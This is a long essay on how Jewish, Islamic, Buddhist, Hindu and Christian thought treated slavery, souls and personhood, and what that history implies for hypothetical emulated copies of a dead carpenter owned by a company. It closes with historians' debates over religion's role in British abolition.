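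David Einhorn, a Reform rabbi in Baltimore, replied within a week, according to the Jewish Museum of Maryland's *Remember That You Were a Slave*. He conceded that Abraham had owned slaves but, Sefaria reports, argued that this no more justified slavery than Abraham's two wives justified bigamy. In *Response to “A Bible View of Slavery”*, Einhorn was appalled that a Jew who thanked God every day for deliverance from Egypt could call slavery sinless. He also worried about what Christians would think of rabbis who praised the humanity of their religion where Jews were oppressed and defended slavery where Jews were free. Maryland was a slave state, and Einhorn lost his Baltimore post over his stand and moved to Philadelphia.

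A follower of Raphall could call the carpenter's copies persons and still let the company keep them. Einhorn's argument would protect them more, but only among Jews who already believed the copies could suffer as the Israelites had in Egypt.

### The man made from dust

In the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer, so he concludes that a colleague made the man and tells him to return to his dust. Later Jews called such a being a golem.

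In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Ashkenazi first considered a reason to count a golem in a minyan. The Talmud says that whoever raises an orphan is like the child's parent, so perhaps what a righteous man makes is also his child, and therefore a Jew. But Ashkenazi decided against counting it. Zeira had destroyed a golem, and Ashkenazi reasoned that he would not have done so if it could have been useful in a minyan. He did not think Zeira had committed murder, because the Hebrew of Genesis 9:6 can be read as forbidding the killing of "a human within a human", which Ashkenazi took to mean someone who had formed in a mother's womb.

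Neither step is very secure. A later rabbi, Haim Yosef David Azulai, suggested that Zeira might have destroyed the man because he was dangerous, however useful he was. Adam did not come from a womb either, and few rabbis would say that Cain could have killed him without committing murder. Not counting in a minyan also proves little about whether someone is human, since Rabbi Eliezer's slave did not count until he was freed, and Orthodox synagogues still do not count women.

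Other rabbis cared more about the golem's silence. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, thought it showed that the golem had no intelligence, and compared him to a dog that has learned to fetch. Gershon Henoch Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, agreed that Rava's man was only an animal in human shape. But Leiner believed a perfectly righteous person could make a fully sentient man, whom Jewish law would treat as human "for all matters". In the twentieth century Avraham Karelitz, an influential Orthodox authority, thought a man made this way probably had no human rights.

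The carpenter's copies would have answered Rabbi Zeira. The carpenter was a Christian, so no synagogue would count her copies in a minyan, but a copy of a Jewish carpenter could probably recite the prayers from memory. On Emden's reasoning, such a copy would have a much better claim than the golem. *From Golems to AI*, from the Hasidic organisation Chabad, makes a similar point about robots, which seem less human than a golem in most ways but may be able to speak. On Ashkenazi's reasoning, speech would not help, because no copy is born from a womb. Leiner's view is the most favourable, though he expected the maker to be a saint rather than a company.

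In *AI, Autonomous Machines & Halakhah*, a ruling that Conservative Judaism's law committee approved in 2019, Nevins calls it reductive to define a person as someone born to a person, and dangerous to define personhood by any one ability, since some human beings will always lack it. He still excludes machines, because they have no sense of self, obligation or guilt. "Intelligence can be manufactured, but not the soul," he writes. He was describing the machines of 2019. An emulated mind would remember making promises and feeling guilty when it broke them, so a rabbi who wanted to exclude it would have to rely on the claim about the soul, for which Nevins gives little separate argument.

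### Abolition in Muslim countries

Islamic law allowed slavery but limited how it could begin. Clarence-Smith explains in *Islam and Slavery* that the law forbade enslaving free Muslims and, in most cases, peaceful non-Muslim subjects. It also banned the sale of children and enslavement for debt, though local custom often permitted both. Lawful slaves were therefore mainly captives from wars against unbelievers and the children of slaves. A captive who converted after capture remained a slave. The Qur'an praises owners who free slaves and prescribes freeing a slave as a penance for certain sins, but a pious owner could free several people in his lifetime and buy others to replace them.

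Ahmad Bey, who ruled Tunis under loose Ottoman authority, closed the slave market in 1841 and then declared that everyone born in the country was free. On 23 January 1846 he freed the remaining slaves. Three days later he wrote to his senior religious judges to ask for their support. *The Bey, the mufti and the scattered pearls* (Van der Haven, 2006) translates the letter.

The bey argued that most owners in Tunis had no lawful claim to their slaves, not that Islam forbade slavery. Many of the slaves came from parts of Africa where people had been Muslims for centuries, so raiders had probably captured free Muslims. Muhammad Bayram, the chief jurist of one of the two legal schools, agreed that free people and lawful slaves had become so mixed that every person's status was in doubt. The bey also wrote that owners were harming people whom the Prophet had called their brothers, and that the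 law aspires to freedom.

Ahmad Bey doubted that slaves were lawfully owned and resolved the doubt in their favour. Rome had raised nearly the same doubt about African slaves in 1686, but Catholic owners could still assume that their title was good. Ahmad Bey added that Muslims should give up even a permitted practice if it was likely to lead them into a forbidden one. A Muslim government could use this principle to ban the ownership of emulated minds if it decided that owners were likely to do wrong, without first deciding whether the minds were persons.

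Montana (2023) argues in *Ahmad Bey’s 1846 Istiftāʾ* that the bey acted chiefly to protect his own authority, so religion was probably not his main motive. Slaves were running away to European consulates, and one visitor estimated that the British consulate had freed more than a thousand in a single year. In 1842 the Austrian consul sheltered a runaway and insisted on dealing with her master directly, as if the bey did not govern his own subjects. France had already conquered neighbouring Algiers. The bey openly mentioned these political interests in his letter, and he had signed the decree before he consulted the judges.

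His successor, Mohammad Bey, cited Islamic law when he refused to recognise the decree, and in 1858 he sent for slaves from Bornu, near Lake Chad. *Slavery in Tunisia between prohibition and permissibility (1846-1890)* (2024) dates the end of slavery there to 1890, under French rule.

Muslim scholars elsewhere made broader arguments from the 1870s on. Ahmad al-Nasiri of Morocco held that no war since the time of the Prophet's companions had been truly holy, so all later captures were unlawful and every slave should go free. Sayyid Amir Ali, a lawyer from Bengal, argued that the Prophet had opposed slavery but would have lost his followers if he had banned it. Francis Wayland had explained the apostles' silence on slavery in a similar way. Sayyid Ahmad Khan, also in India, thought the Prophet had forbidden new enslavement and that Muslims had been disobeying him ever since.

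Abul A'la Mawdudi, who founded an influential Islamist party in India in 1941, refused to renounce slavery. In an interview (De Lauri and Clarence-Smith, 2016), Clarence-Smith thinks such resistance to abolition became more entrenched in Islam than in any other major religion, and he cites the Islamic State's enslavement of Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq. In *Islam and the Abolition of Slavery*, a review of Clarence-Smith's book of the same name, Haque objects that most of the book's information comes from non-Islamic sources. Most Muslim scholars today reject slavery, and many condemned the Islamic State for reviving it.

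### The spirit that God breathes in

The Qur'an says that God shaped the first man from clay and breathed his spirit into him. According to a hadith, a report of the Prophet's words, an angel breathes the spirit into each embryo, and many jurists date this event to 120 days after conception. Another hadith warns that on the Day of Judgment God will order people who made images of living things to breathe life into those images, and the makers will fail. A Muslim could easily apply that warning to a company that claimed to have made a mind.

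In the Qur'an, Jesus makes a bird out of clay and breathes into it, and it comes alive by God's permission. So a made thing can live if God wants it to. The Qur'an gives little detail about how this happens, and its answer to people who ask about the spirit is that they have been given little knowledge.

Muslim theologians disagreed about what the spirit is. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, described it as having no size or place. In the fourteenth century, Ibn Qayyim thought it was a very fine body that spreads through the flesh as water does through a rose. A brain scan would presumably miss such a spirit, as it might miss the fine matter that Latter-day Saints believe in.

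Al-Ghazali also defended the view that created things have no power of their own. Cotton burns when it touches fire because God burns it, as he usually does when the two meet. If that is right, the carpenter's nerve cells never produced her thoughts. God created each thought when the cells fired, and he could do the same when a processor runs. A follower of al-Ghazali therefore could not rule out the copies just because of their material, but would also have no way to tell whether God was giving them thoughts.

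Islamic legal councils do not appear to have ruled on uploading. The nearest precedent may be human cloning, which the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, forbade in 1997. A similar ban on emulation would do little to settle whether any existing copies were persons, because Islamic law counts a child as a person even if the parents conceived it unlawfully. The bey's letter poses a harder problem for the copies because its presumption of freedom covers the "children of Adam", and Muslims would have to decide, as Christians would, whether copying counts as descent.

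### Buddhist monasteries and streams of consciousness

The Buddha told his lay followers not to trade in living beings, which commentators took to mean people, and early texts say that monks do not accept slaves. But the fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa advised that a monastery could accept slaves if the donor called them attendants. At Pagan, in Burma, kings and nobles gave temples thousands of people and had curses carved in stone against anyone who took them away. Neighbours shunned many of these people's descendants as outcasts into the twentieth century. In Tibet, monasteries owned estates with hereditary peasants until 1959. Historians disagree about whether to call these peasants serfs, since some could pay a fee and leave.

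Buddhists do not believe in a soul that makes somebody the same person from one life to the next. They describe a person as a changing stream of sensations, feelings, perceptions, intentions and consciousness. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. Nothing travels from the first lamp to the second, and the second flame is neither the same as the first nor completely different.

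Buddhist texts compare rebirth to lighting one lamp from another. One lamp can light two others, so the carpenter's two copies need not puzzle a Buddhist. Buddhist texts also allow for birth without a womb. They list four ways to be born, including one in which gods and beings in hell appear without parents.

Tibetan Buddhists also hold that a moment of consciousness can come only from an earlier moment of consciousness, never from matter alone. A program would therefore have a mind only if it became the basis for an existing stream of consciousness. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of his conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama said this might happen if a computer became able to serve as such a basis. He was discussing computers rather than emulated minds, and he joked that a scientist who had spent his whole life with computers might be reborn in one, adding that people would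 have to wait and see.

If his suggestion applies to emulations too, the carpenter's stream would go wherever her past actions led it, perhaps to a baby in another country, and a stranger's stream could enter the copy at the furniture factory. The copy would then have a mind and the carpenter's memories, but its claim to be her would be no stronger than the baby's.

Some Japanese Buddhists set a lower bar for machines. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have the buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. Since 2015, priests at a temple east of Tokyo have held funerals for Sony's robot dogs, many of which technicians then use for spare parts. Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 11* (2023) notes that Michael LaTorra argues for a Buddhist form of transhumanism in a series of interviews. The series also includes Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who rejects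 transhumanism on Jewish grounds.

### Hindu law and the self behind the mind

The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Hindu law book, lists seven kinds of slave, including war captives and people born in the owner's house. It also states that a Shudra, a member of the lowest of the four social classes, remains a servant by nature even if his master frees him. Another law book, attributed to Narada, gives more detail on how slaves became free. The master took a water jar from the slave's shoulder, smashed it, and declared three times that the slave was now free. Temples in southern India accepted people as gifts, and some families sold themselves to a temple during famines.

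In 1843 the British government of India stopped its courts from enforcing claims to own slaves, but debt bondage and caste continued. B. R. Ambedkar, born into a caste that other Hindus considered untouchable, publicly burned a copy of the *Laws of Manu* in 1927 and became a Buddhist in 1956. Other reformers stayed Hindu and quoted the *Bhagavad Gita*, in which a wise man sees the same self in a priest, a cow, an elephant, a dog and an outcast.

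That self, the *atman*, is different from the mind. In the Samkhya and Vedanta schools, memory, reasoning and even the sense of being "I" belong to a subtle body made of fine matter. The self is the consciousness that witnesses them. When somebody dies, the subtle body carries their habits and memories into another life, which the *Gita* compares to changing worn-out clothes.

These Hindus could admit that engineers had copied the carpenter's mind and still ask whether anyone was aware of what it thought. Most Christian dualists would find it harder to admit that the mind had been copied, because they assign thinking to the soul. Hindu schools would also differ from one another on whether anyone was aware. Advaita Vedanta teaches that there is only one self, which every mind reflects, as many pots of water reflect one sun. The engineers would only have to make something clear enough to reflect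 that self, and nobody knows whether a computer could. Dualist schools such as Madhva's teach that each being has its own eternal self. For them, both copies would need selves that already existed, and the carpenter's could go to at most one of them.

The *Yoga Sutras*, a manual probably about 1,600 years old, say that an advanced yogi can create extra minds out of the sense of "I", and that his original mind directs them all. This fits the carpenter's case badly, because she is dead and only the company directs her copies.

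### Deleting a copy and selling one

Buddhists and Hindus could probably accept that the copies had minds more easily than Jews and Muslims could accept that they were human. This would help the copies most if the company wanted to delete them. The first Buddhist precept forbids killing any sentient being, so a Buddhist manager who thought a copy was only as aware as an ox would still have a reason to leave it running. Many Hindus would agree, although the *Gita* says nobody can kill the self. Ashkenazi's ruling would allow the deletion, while Leiner would call it murder if he believed the copy was fully sentient.

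Buddhist and Hindu belief in rebirth would protect the copies less if the company wanted to sell them. Buddhist and Hindu farmers have always bought and sold oxen, which they believe have been reborn many times and may once have been human. To protect the copies from sale, they would have to decide that the copies were more like people than like oxen. Even this might not be enough, since people in Buddhist and Hindu societies have also owned slaves. Leiner's view would not necessarily prevent a sale either, because Jewish law once let people own human beings. But modern Jews and Muslims who reject slavery would also oppose owning a copy once they accepted it as human.

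None of these religions has a single authority who could settle the question. A company in Jerusalem could find one rabbi who followed Ashkenazi and another who followed Leiner, and muftis in Cairo and Jakarta could also disagree. The Tunisian judges never had to choose between their own opinions, because the bey had already decided. A government that wanted to free the copies could also decide first and ask the scholars for their reasons afterwards.

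## Whether recognising a soul led to freedom

Islamic law was clear that a captive who converted to Islam after capture remained a slave. English planters in the seventeenth century were less sure whether baptism freed a slave. They commonly defended slavery by arguing that Africans were heathens, and many Europeans thought Christians should not enslave one another. A planter who let a minister baptise his slaves might therefore lose the right to keep them.

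This fear had some basis. In 1655 Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an enslaved woman and an English member of Virginia's assembly, sued for her freedom. A committee of the assembly took her side, partly because her father was free and partly because she was a baptised Christian who could explain her faith. She won her case the next year.

The assembly later removed both grounds. A 1662 act, reprinted in CSULB's *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*, made children slaves or free according to their mother's condition. In 1667 the assembly declared that baptism "doth not alter the condition of the person as to his bondage or ffreedome", according to the text in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An act declaring that baptisme of slaves doth not exempt them from* (2020). The lawmakers explained that masters would be more willing to let their slaves become Christians once they no longer feared that baptism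 might free them. They assumed that slaves had souls to save but kept them enslaved. Maryland passed a similar law in 1671 and New York in 1706.

A few places officially offered slaves freedom if they converted. On St Helena, a South Atlantic island governed by the East India Company, Black workers could in theory become free planters if they converted and served for three to seven years. Bennett (2022), in *Slavery in Early St Helena, Part Two*, thinks the settlers probably kept them as permanent slaves anyway. After slaveholders in Barbados discovered a plot among their slaves in 1675, the Company sent no more instructions to free baptised slaves in its territories. In 1693 the king of Spain offered freedom to slaves who escaped from English colonies to Florida and became Catholics. But Spanish owners kept their own Catholic slaves, so he probably made the offer more out of rivalry with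 England than from any belief about baptism.

### Morgan Godwyn's case for baptism

Some planters avoided the problem more simply, by denying that Africans were human. Morgan Godwyn, an Anglican minister who had worked in Virginia and Barbados, reported that they privately told one another that Africans looked like men but were "indeed no Men". Godwyn blamed this idea on greed and laziness. He saw that if Africans were not human, nobody had to teach them religion and their owners need not feel guilty.

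Godwyn answered the planters in *The Negro's and Indians Advocate* (1680). He pointed out that Africans talked and laughed, learned trades, and could read and write. The carpenter's copies would meet most of these criteria too. In *Preface and Introduction from The Negro’s and Indians Advocate*, Godwyn concluded that Africans, enslaved or free, have the same natural right as anyone else to practise religion. He also argued that no inconvenience can excuse Christians from their duty to spread their faith, and that the inconveniences planters feared would turn out not to exist.

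Godwyn did not argue that people with souls should be free. He promised on his title page that baptism would do "no Prejudice to any Man's just Interest", and assured owners that Christianity taught slaves to obey.

Yet in an 1883 speech, Frederick Douglass praised Godwyn's book as the first publication he knew of to defend "any right of the Negro" (quoted in Tucker, 2020, *"The Starting Point" of the Abolitionist Movement*). Douglass had a point, because once owners admit that a slave has one right, somebody can ask what else the slave needs to use it. A right to worship, for example, is little use to someone who has to work on Sundays. But Godwyn did not ask that question, and Philadelphia's Quakers did not ban slaveholding until 96 years after his book appeared.

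### How missionaries helped to build Christian slavery

The historian Katharine Gerbner thinks missionaries like Godwyn strengthened slavery. Her *Christian Slavery* (2018) begins with what she calls "Protestant Supremacy", under which planters treated Christianity as a mark of free people and kept slaves out of the churches. Anglican clergy supported this arrangement, and according to AAIHS's *From Protestant Supremacy to Christian Slavery*, they regularly read the Barbados slave laws aloud.

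Quaker, Anglican and Moravian (German Protestant) missionaries wanted to bring slaves into their churches, but planters attacked the missionaries and blamed them for revolts. The missionaries replied that Christianity would make slaves loyal and hardworking, and they asked for laws to reassure the owners. Elias Neau, an Anglican who ran a school for enslaved people in New York, lobbied for laws that would make it easier to convert slaves.

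In *Q&A with Katharine Gerbner, author of Christian Slavery* (Beales, 2019), Gerbner said that Quakers who owned slaves sometimes made a stronger case for spiritual equality than others did, but that their aim was to defend slavery. By the nineteenth century, slaveholders were reusing the missionaries' arguments to argue that slavery was a Christian institution. Southern ministers such as Furman and Thornwell could therefore preach that slaves had immortal souls without alarming the planters in their congregations.

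Missionaries needed owners' permission to reach slaves, so they had a practical reason to reassure the owners. Some may have privately hoped for more, but the laws missionaries had asked for stayed in force.

Enslaved Christians often drew a different conclusion. Gerbner finds that many of them sought baptism partly because it could bring reading lessons, which they associated with freedom. Neau worried that his pupils came only for the books. In 1712 about thirty enslaved New Yorkers revolted, and the authorities accused two of his pupils of taking part. The assembly then restricted teaching and conversion. In 1723 some baptised slaves in Virginia wrote to the bishop of London, asking him to free them and have their children taught. They did not sign the letter because they feared their masters would hang them.

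As more Africans were baptised, lawmakers who had used "Christian" to mean a free person began to write "white" instead. The Junto's *Katharine Gerbner, Christian Slavery* (2019) describes this as a response to baptisms, which had weakened the religious excuse for slavery. Recognising slaves' souls therefore had some effect, but lawmakers could undo it by changing one word. If a church persuaded the public that emulated minds had souls, a government could likewise restrict freedom to people born of human parents.

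### The Codrington plantations

The Society for the Propagation of the Gospel, the Church of England society that supplied Neau with religious tracts, also owned two sugar plantations in Barbados. Christopher Codrington, a governor of the Leeward Islands, left them to the Society when he died in 1710. He wanted the Society to keep at least 300 slaves there and maintain a college whose members would study medicine and divinity, so that they could care for people's bodies and souls.

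In 1699 Christopher Codrington called it "very barbarous" that planters cared so little for their slaves' bodies and even less for their souls. That year he also complained about slaves who had escaped to French colonies, partly because French owners gave their slaves so many religious holidays. He insisted that the escaped slaves were property, like cattle, and that Christianity did not "destroy the right of tenure by which slaves are held". All Souls College's *Christopher Codrington and the welfare of the enslaved on his plantations* (2024) quotes these remarks from his letters and finds no clear evidence that he ever had his slaves taught religion.

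The Society did little better. By 1730 it had baptised only 37 people on the plantations, 15 of them children. In 1745 its missionary found fewer than 20 who could repeat the catechism, none older than 13. Many of the adults knew little English, had religions of their own, and needed their Sundays to grow food. The school that opened in 1745 admitted only white boys.

Between 1724 and 1732, when more slaves were running away than at any other time, the Society's managers branded newly bought Africans on the chest with the word "SOCIETY". The Society's president was usually the archbishop of Canterbury. Fulham Palace's *Church of England’s plantations in Barbados* notes that in 1733 the bishop of London showed the Society a letter about unpaid tax on its slaves, so the bishops must have known about the slaveholding.

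In a passage on Barbados Photo Gallery, the historian Richard Dunn estimates that six people died on the plantations for every child born there. Between 1712 and 1761, the Society spent nearly £15,000 on 450 Africans, an average of £33 each, to replace people who had died, but the enslaved population still fell by a third.

Strickland's *The Enslaved on the Codrington Estates* lists more than 1,400 people enslaved there between 1731 and 1834. *The Codrington Project*, by the Society (now called USPG), gives a lower estimate of 600 to 1,200 for the whole period. Strickland's figure is probably closer because it comes from names in the surviving registers, none of which date from before 1731.

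In 1783 Beilby Porteus, then bishop of Chester, preached to the Society and urged it to treat its slaves more humanely than other planters did. Conditions later improved, but drivers kept using the whip in the fields until September 1829. When Parliament ended slavery, it paid the Society £8,823 for 411 people, or about £21 each, and the people themselves received nothing.

The Society has since apologised, and in 2023 it pledged about £7 million for work in Barbados over 10 to 15 years. The work includes helping tenants on the estate, many of them descended from the people enslaved there, to own their land. About 30 had received deeds by mid-2026, according to USPG's *Renewal & Reconciliation* (2026). Roberts (2026) reports in *Codrington Trust defends $18M reparations project amid community concerns* that residents were calling for urgent action.

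Also in 2023, a council representing Anglican churches around the world met in Ghana and grieved over the Church's "abject failure to see the image of God in all human beings". This may fairly describe how people behaved, but not what they taught. The Society existed to save souls and never denied that Africans had them. A member of the council could answer that anyone who truly saw God's image in a man would not brand him. But on that definition, nobody could tell whether a church had recognised God's image in a being until the church had decided how to treat that being.

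### What turned equality into a demand for freedom

The Society's theology was close to that of many people who later condemned it. Coffey concludes that there was no necessary connection between evangelical belief and abolitionism, and the same seems true of belief in the slave's soul. Pope Paul III argued in *Sublimis Deus* that the Indians should be free because they could receive the faith, but he later let Romans buy and sell slaves. Christians who demanded freedom for slaves needed premises beyond the belief that slaves had souls.

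One argument against slavery was that ownership kept slaves from obeying God. Quakers and missionaries complained that a master could sell a woman away from her husband or make her work on the Sabbath. When the Countess of Huntingdon told the Quaker Anthony Benezet that freeing slaves' souls mattered more than freeing them from slavery, he answered that God also stirs people to deliver others from "outward as well as spiritual oppression". But an owner could meet much of this complaint by giving slaves Sundays off and keeping married couples together. So on its own, this argument tended to lead to rules for masters rather than abolition, such as the rules Rome issued in 1866.

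Emulated minds would probably strengthen this premise. Thornwell defended slavery by saying that nobody could own another man's conscience. No planter could remove a slave's wish to pray, but a company that could edit the carpenter's copies might be able to, or could restart a copy from a file saved before the copy repented of something. Even a kind owner would keep this power, so a Christian who objected to it would have reason to object to ownership itself.

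Abolitionists also needed to believe that owning somebody is itself a sin, which a master could repent of only by freeing his slaves. If the sin was cruelty, he could repent and keep them. Jonathan Edwards baptised Black children and hoped that many Africans would one day be theologians, but he never called slaveholding a sin. Porteus objected to the way the Society treated its slaves, so he proposed kinder treatment. By 1791 Edwards's son was telling his audience that God now commanded everyone to repent of slaveholding.

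Finally, somebody had to make the owners obey. Quakers did this by disowning members who held slaves, and two Capuchin friars in Havana tried to by refusing slaveholders absolution. American Methodists agreed that slavery was an abomination but suspended their rule against it after about six months. Samuel Hopkins, a minister in the slaving port of Newport, Rhode Island, attacked slavery so often that he came into conflict with members of his congregation. The Society itself owned the Codrington plantations in Barbados, so it had no separate owner to discipline.

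A church would find it harder to discipline the company that owns the carpenter's copies. The company is a legal person but not a church member, so a bishop could not excommunicate it. He could discipline the managers or shareholders who belonged to his church, but each could say that the company owned the copies.

### Baptised copies and owned copies

Suppose the company also scans one of the carpenter's apprentices, who was never baptised, and the copy asks a minister for baptism. The company would probably want to know, as Virginia's planters did, whether baptism would affect its property. A minister who wanted to keep visiting the copies would have good reason to say it wouldn't, and might even support a law to that effect. The copy could then be a full member of his congregation while the company went on hiring it out. If churches followed the pattern that Gerbner describes, those most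 eager to welcome emulated minds could end up assuring owners that baptism didn't threaten their property.

A church that thought emulated minds had no souls could still condemn cruelty to them. In 1824 Arthur Broome, an Anglican clergyman in London, called the meeting that founded the first national society against cruelty to animals, and Wilberforce was among its early supporters. They did not need to believe horses had immortal souls, because the Bible says a righteous man cares for the life of his animal. Parliament had already passed a law against cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, seven years before the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel stopped using the whip on enslaved people in its fields.

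The law of 1822 left farmers free to sell or slaughter their cattle. Rules based on it might stop the company from running a copy in constant pain, but not from selling or deleting it. Some churches might go further without mentioning souls, for example if they accepted the Quaker argument that owning slaves corrupts the owner. Such a church could forbid its members to own the apprentice's copy while refusing to baptise it.

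## How much of abolition was due to religion

A church that forbade its members to own the apprentice's copy would do nothing for copies with other owners. Freeing all enslaved people took laws, and most of the politicians who passed the British laws were neither Quakers nor evangelicals. Historians have argued since the 1940s about how much religion contributed to abolition.

*The Legacy of Abolition of Slavery* (2023) argues that people with Judeo-Christian beliefs led the movement in Britain and America and supplied most of its support. This is probably true, but it is weaker evidence of religion's influence than it seems, because nearly everybody in both countries was at least nominally Christian, including the slaveholders. Clergy wrote almost half of the defences of slavery published in America, and Christians had lived with slavery for some 1,700 years before anyone organised a national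 campaign against it. Better evidence comes from comparing places where a certain kind of religion was more or less common, and from checking who kept opposing slavery when it cost them money.

### The rival explanations

Historians who see religion as the main cause of abolition usually stress what was new in the religion of the time. Roger Anstey argued in the 1970s that evangelicals thought so much about redemption that they were inclined to preach freedom from physical as well as spiritual bondage. If he was right, opposition to slavery should have been strongest where revivals took place, and believers should have accepted losses to end slavery.

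The historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for Britain's early industry. As industry grew, the sugar colonies mattered less, and manufacturers came to resent the laws that protected colonial sugar from cheaper competitors. His argument implies that Britain turned against slavery when slavery was becoming a poor investment. Coffey notes that Williams called the abolitionists "a brilliant band" but found "a certain smugness" in Wilberforce.

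The American historian David Brion Davis proposed a less direct link to capitalism in 1975. He argued that attacking slavery helped employers to see wage labour as free and fair, however bad conditions were in their own factories. He did not think they were lying about their motives. If he was right, employers should have been prominent among abolitionists and had less to say about suffering at home. Wilberforce fits this theory fairly well, since he sat on a secret parliamentary committee that investigated unrest among British workers in 1817.

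Thomas Haskell replied in 1985 that the market had changed how people thought about responsibility. People rarely feel guilty about suffering they have no idea how to prevent. Merchants who traded overseas had to keep promises and predict the effects of their decisions months later and thousands of miles away. Haskell thought people with these habits could begin to see a slave's suffering as something they were involved in and could stop. He would expect experienced long-distance traders to be among the first to object to slavery.

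Christopher Leslie Brown's focus in *Moral Capital* (2006) is more on why people acted against slavery than on why they disapproved of it. In the Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he distinguishes holding a value from feeling compelled to act on it. Many people in the eighteenth century were horrified by the slave trade but did nothing. Brown thinks the American Revolution helped move people in Britain to act, because it made slavery a test of each side's claim to love liberty. If he is right, abolitionist activity should have surged around the end of the war in 1783.

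In *The Slave's Cause* (2016), Manisha Sinha argues that Black people, free and enslaved, began the abolition movement and kept it radical by running away, rebelling, petitioning and writing. She treats white reformers as their allies. If she is right, advances in abolition should often have followed actions by enslaved people.

### Whether British slavery was failing

Seymour Drescher attacked Williams's account of abolition in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain committed economic suicide. The figures are hard to reconcile with Williams's account. British ships carried 52 percent of the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–1807, the period in which Parliament abolished the slave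 trade. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, adds that investors in the slave trade normally earned a steady return of a little under 10 percent.

The decline came after abolition. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

Most economic historians now side with Drescher on this point, but Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden among the dissenters. Ryden argues that planters had produced too much sugar by 1807 and that its price had collapsed. A glut may have made some members of Parliament more willing to stop the supply of new slaves, but it does not explain why abolitionists had been demanding this for twenty years, including years when sugar sold well.

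Part of Williams's argument has held up better. Recent research by Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth finds that slaveholding wealth sped up industrialisation in Britain. Slavery could also have become less important to the economy as a whole while remaining profitable for planters, which would have left them with fewer powerful allies.

### What Britain gave up

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimated that by leaving the slave trade and trying to suppress other countries' slave trades, Britain lost 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and about 5,000 British lives. Most of the dead were sailors and soldiers who died of disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

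Most of the 1.78 percent was trade that British merchants gave up. The two largest items are the slave trade, at 0.55 percent, and lost exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54 percent. The navy, the diplomats and the courts together cost only 0.05 percent. The total therefore depends heavily on guesses about how trade would have grown without abolition. The items in the table add up to 1.95 percent, which is 0.17 percent more than the stated total. Lost exports to West Africa account for exactly that amount, and may have been left out because they overlap with another item.

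Even a much lower figure would be hard to explain by self-interest, and people at the time knew they were paying. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose sales in Africa. In 1833 the government expected the £20 million in compensation for slave owners to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. Duties that protected British colonial sugar from competition then cost consumers at least £5 million a year until 1846. But there was a limit to what the public would pay, and that year Parliament began to equalise the duties, which let in more sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil.

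Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's sacrifice mainly through Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. These Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt system that also oppressed them at home. They feared that God would punish the whole nation for it, which made a loss of trade seem minor. Kaufmann and Pape think a general love of humanity would have been too weak a motive, noting that the abolitionists had little respect for African cultures.

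But the three largest groups of Dissenters made up only about 3.5 percent of English adults in 1807, and Wilberforce could rely on only about thirty members of the Commons. The slave owners' core support was about the same size. The other members had to choose between them, and abolition suited both main parties. The Tories could use it to look responsive to the public without giving more people the vote, and for the Whigs it was the part of their reform programme that met the least resistance. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll". A logroll is normally a trade of votes. Wilberforce's group had nothing to trade, because it would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, but the parties helped it anyway to gain credit for abolition.

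After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters and often decided close elections. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that political circumstances mattered most, and that without them the Dissenters could not have made the state pay. On this account, religion mattered because it kept some people from dropping the cause.

### Merchants, manufacturers and Quakers

Merchants who did not become abolitionists are a problem for both Davis's and Haskell's explanations. Stamatov points out that commercial elites in France, and later in Catalonia, firmly supported slavery, though they had as much reason as British employers to praise free labour. He also thinks Haskell's theory implies that slave traders should have been especially likely to become abolitionists, because they managed long voyages, complicated credit and distant partners in a nearly free market. Yet by his account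 not one active British slave trader joined the abolitionists, and none mentioned Africans' suffering in their public quarrels about how to run the trade. John Newton is only a partial exception, since he had been out of the trade for more than thirty years when he published against it.

Haskell could answer that the market gave people an ability they might not use if their income depended on not using it. That is reasonable, but then something other than the market has to explain who used it. Stamatov finds that among British Quakers, religious reformers less involved in business pressured the rich merchants, who gave way. The London committee met at the shop of the printer James Phillips, who was both a successful businessman and the son of a travelling minister who had lobbied Pennsylvania politicians to stop fighting Indians.

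Newer statistical work suggests that manufacturers played a larger part. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, matched 12,124 antislavery petitions to about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. They used coal deposits and the locations of fifteenth-century water mills to estimate how far each parish had industrialised, since abolitionism could not have caused either. Parishes that industrialised sent more petitions. In Manchester's petition of 1806, one of the few to survive, manufacturers were the largest group of signers and tended to sign earlier than others.

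Figueroa and Fouka also looked at 3,463 men in the national biographical dictionary who had reached adulthood by 1787. Of these, 162 subscribed to the new abolition society. Manufacturers were more likely to join than other men and gave more money. Being a Quaker was the only characteristic that predicted joining more strongly than being a manufacturer.

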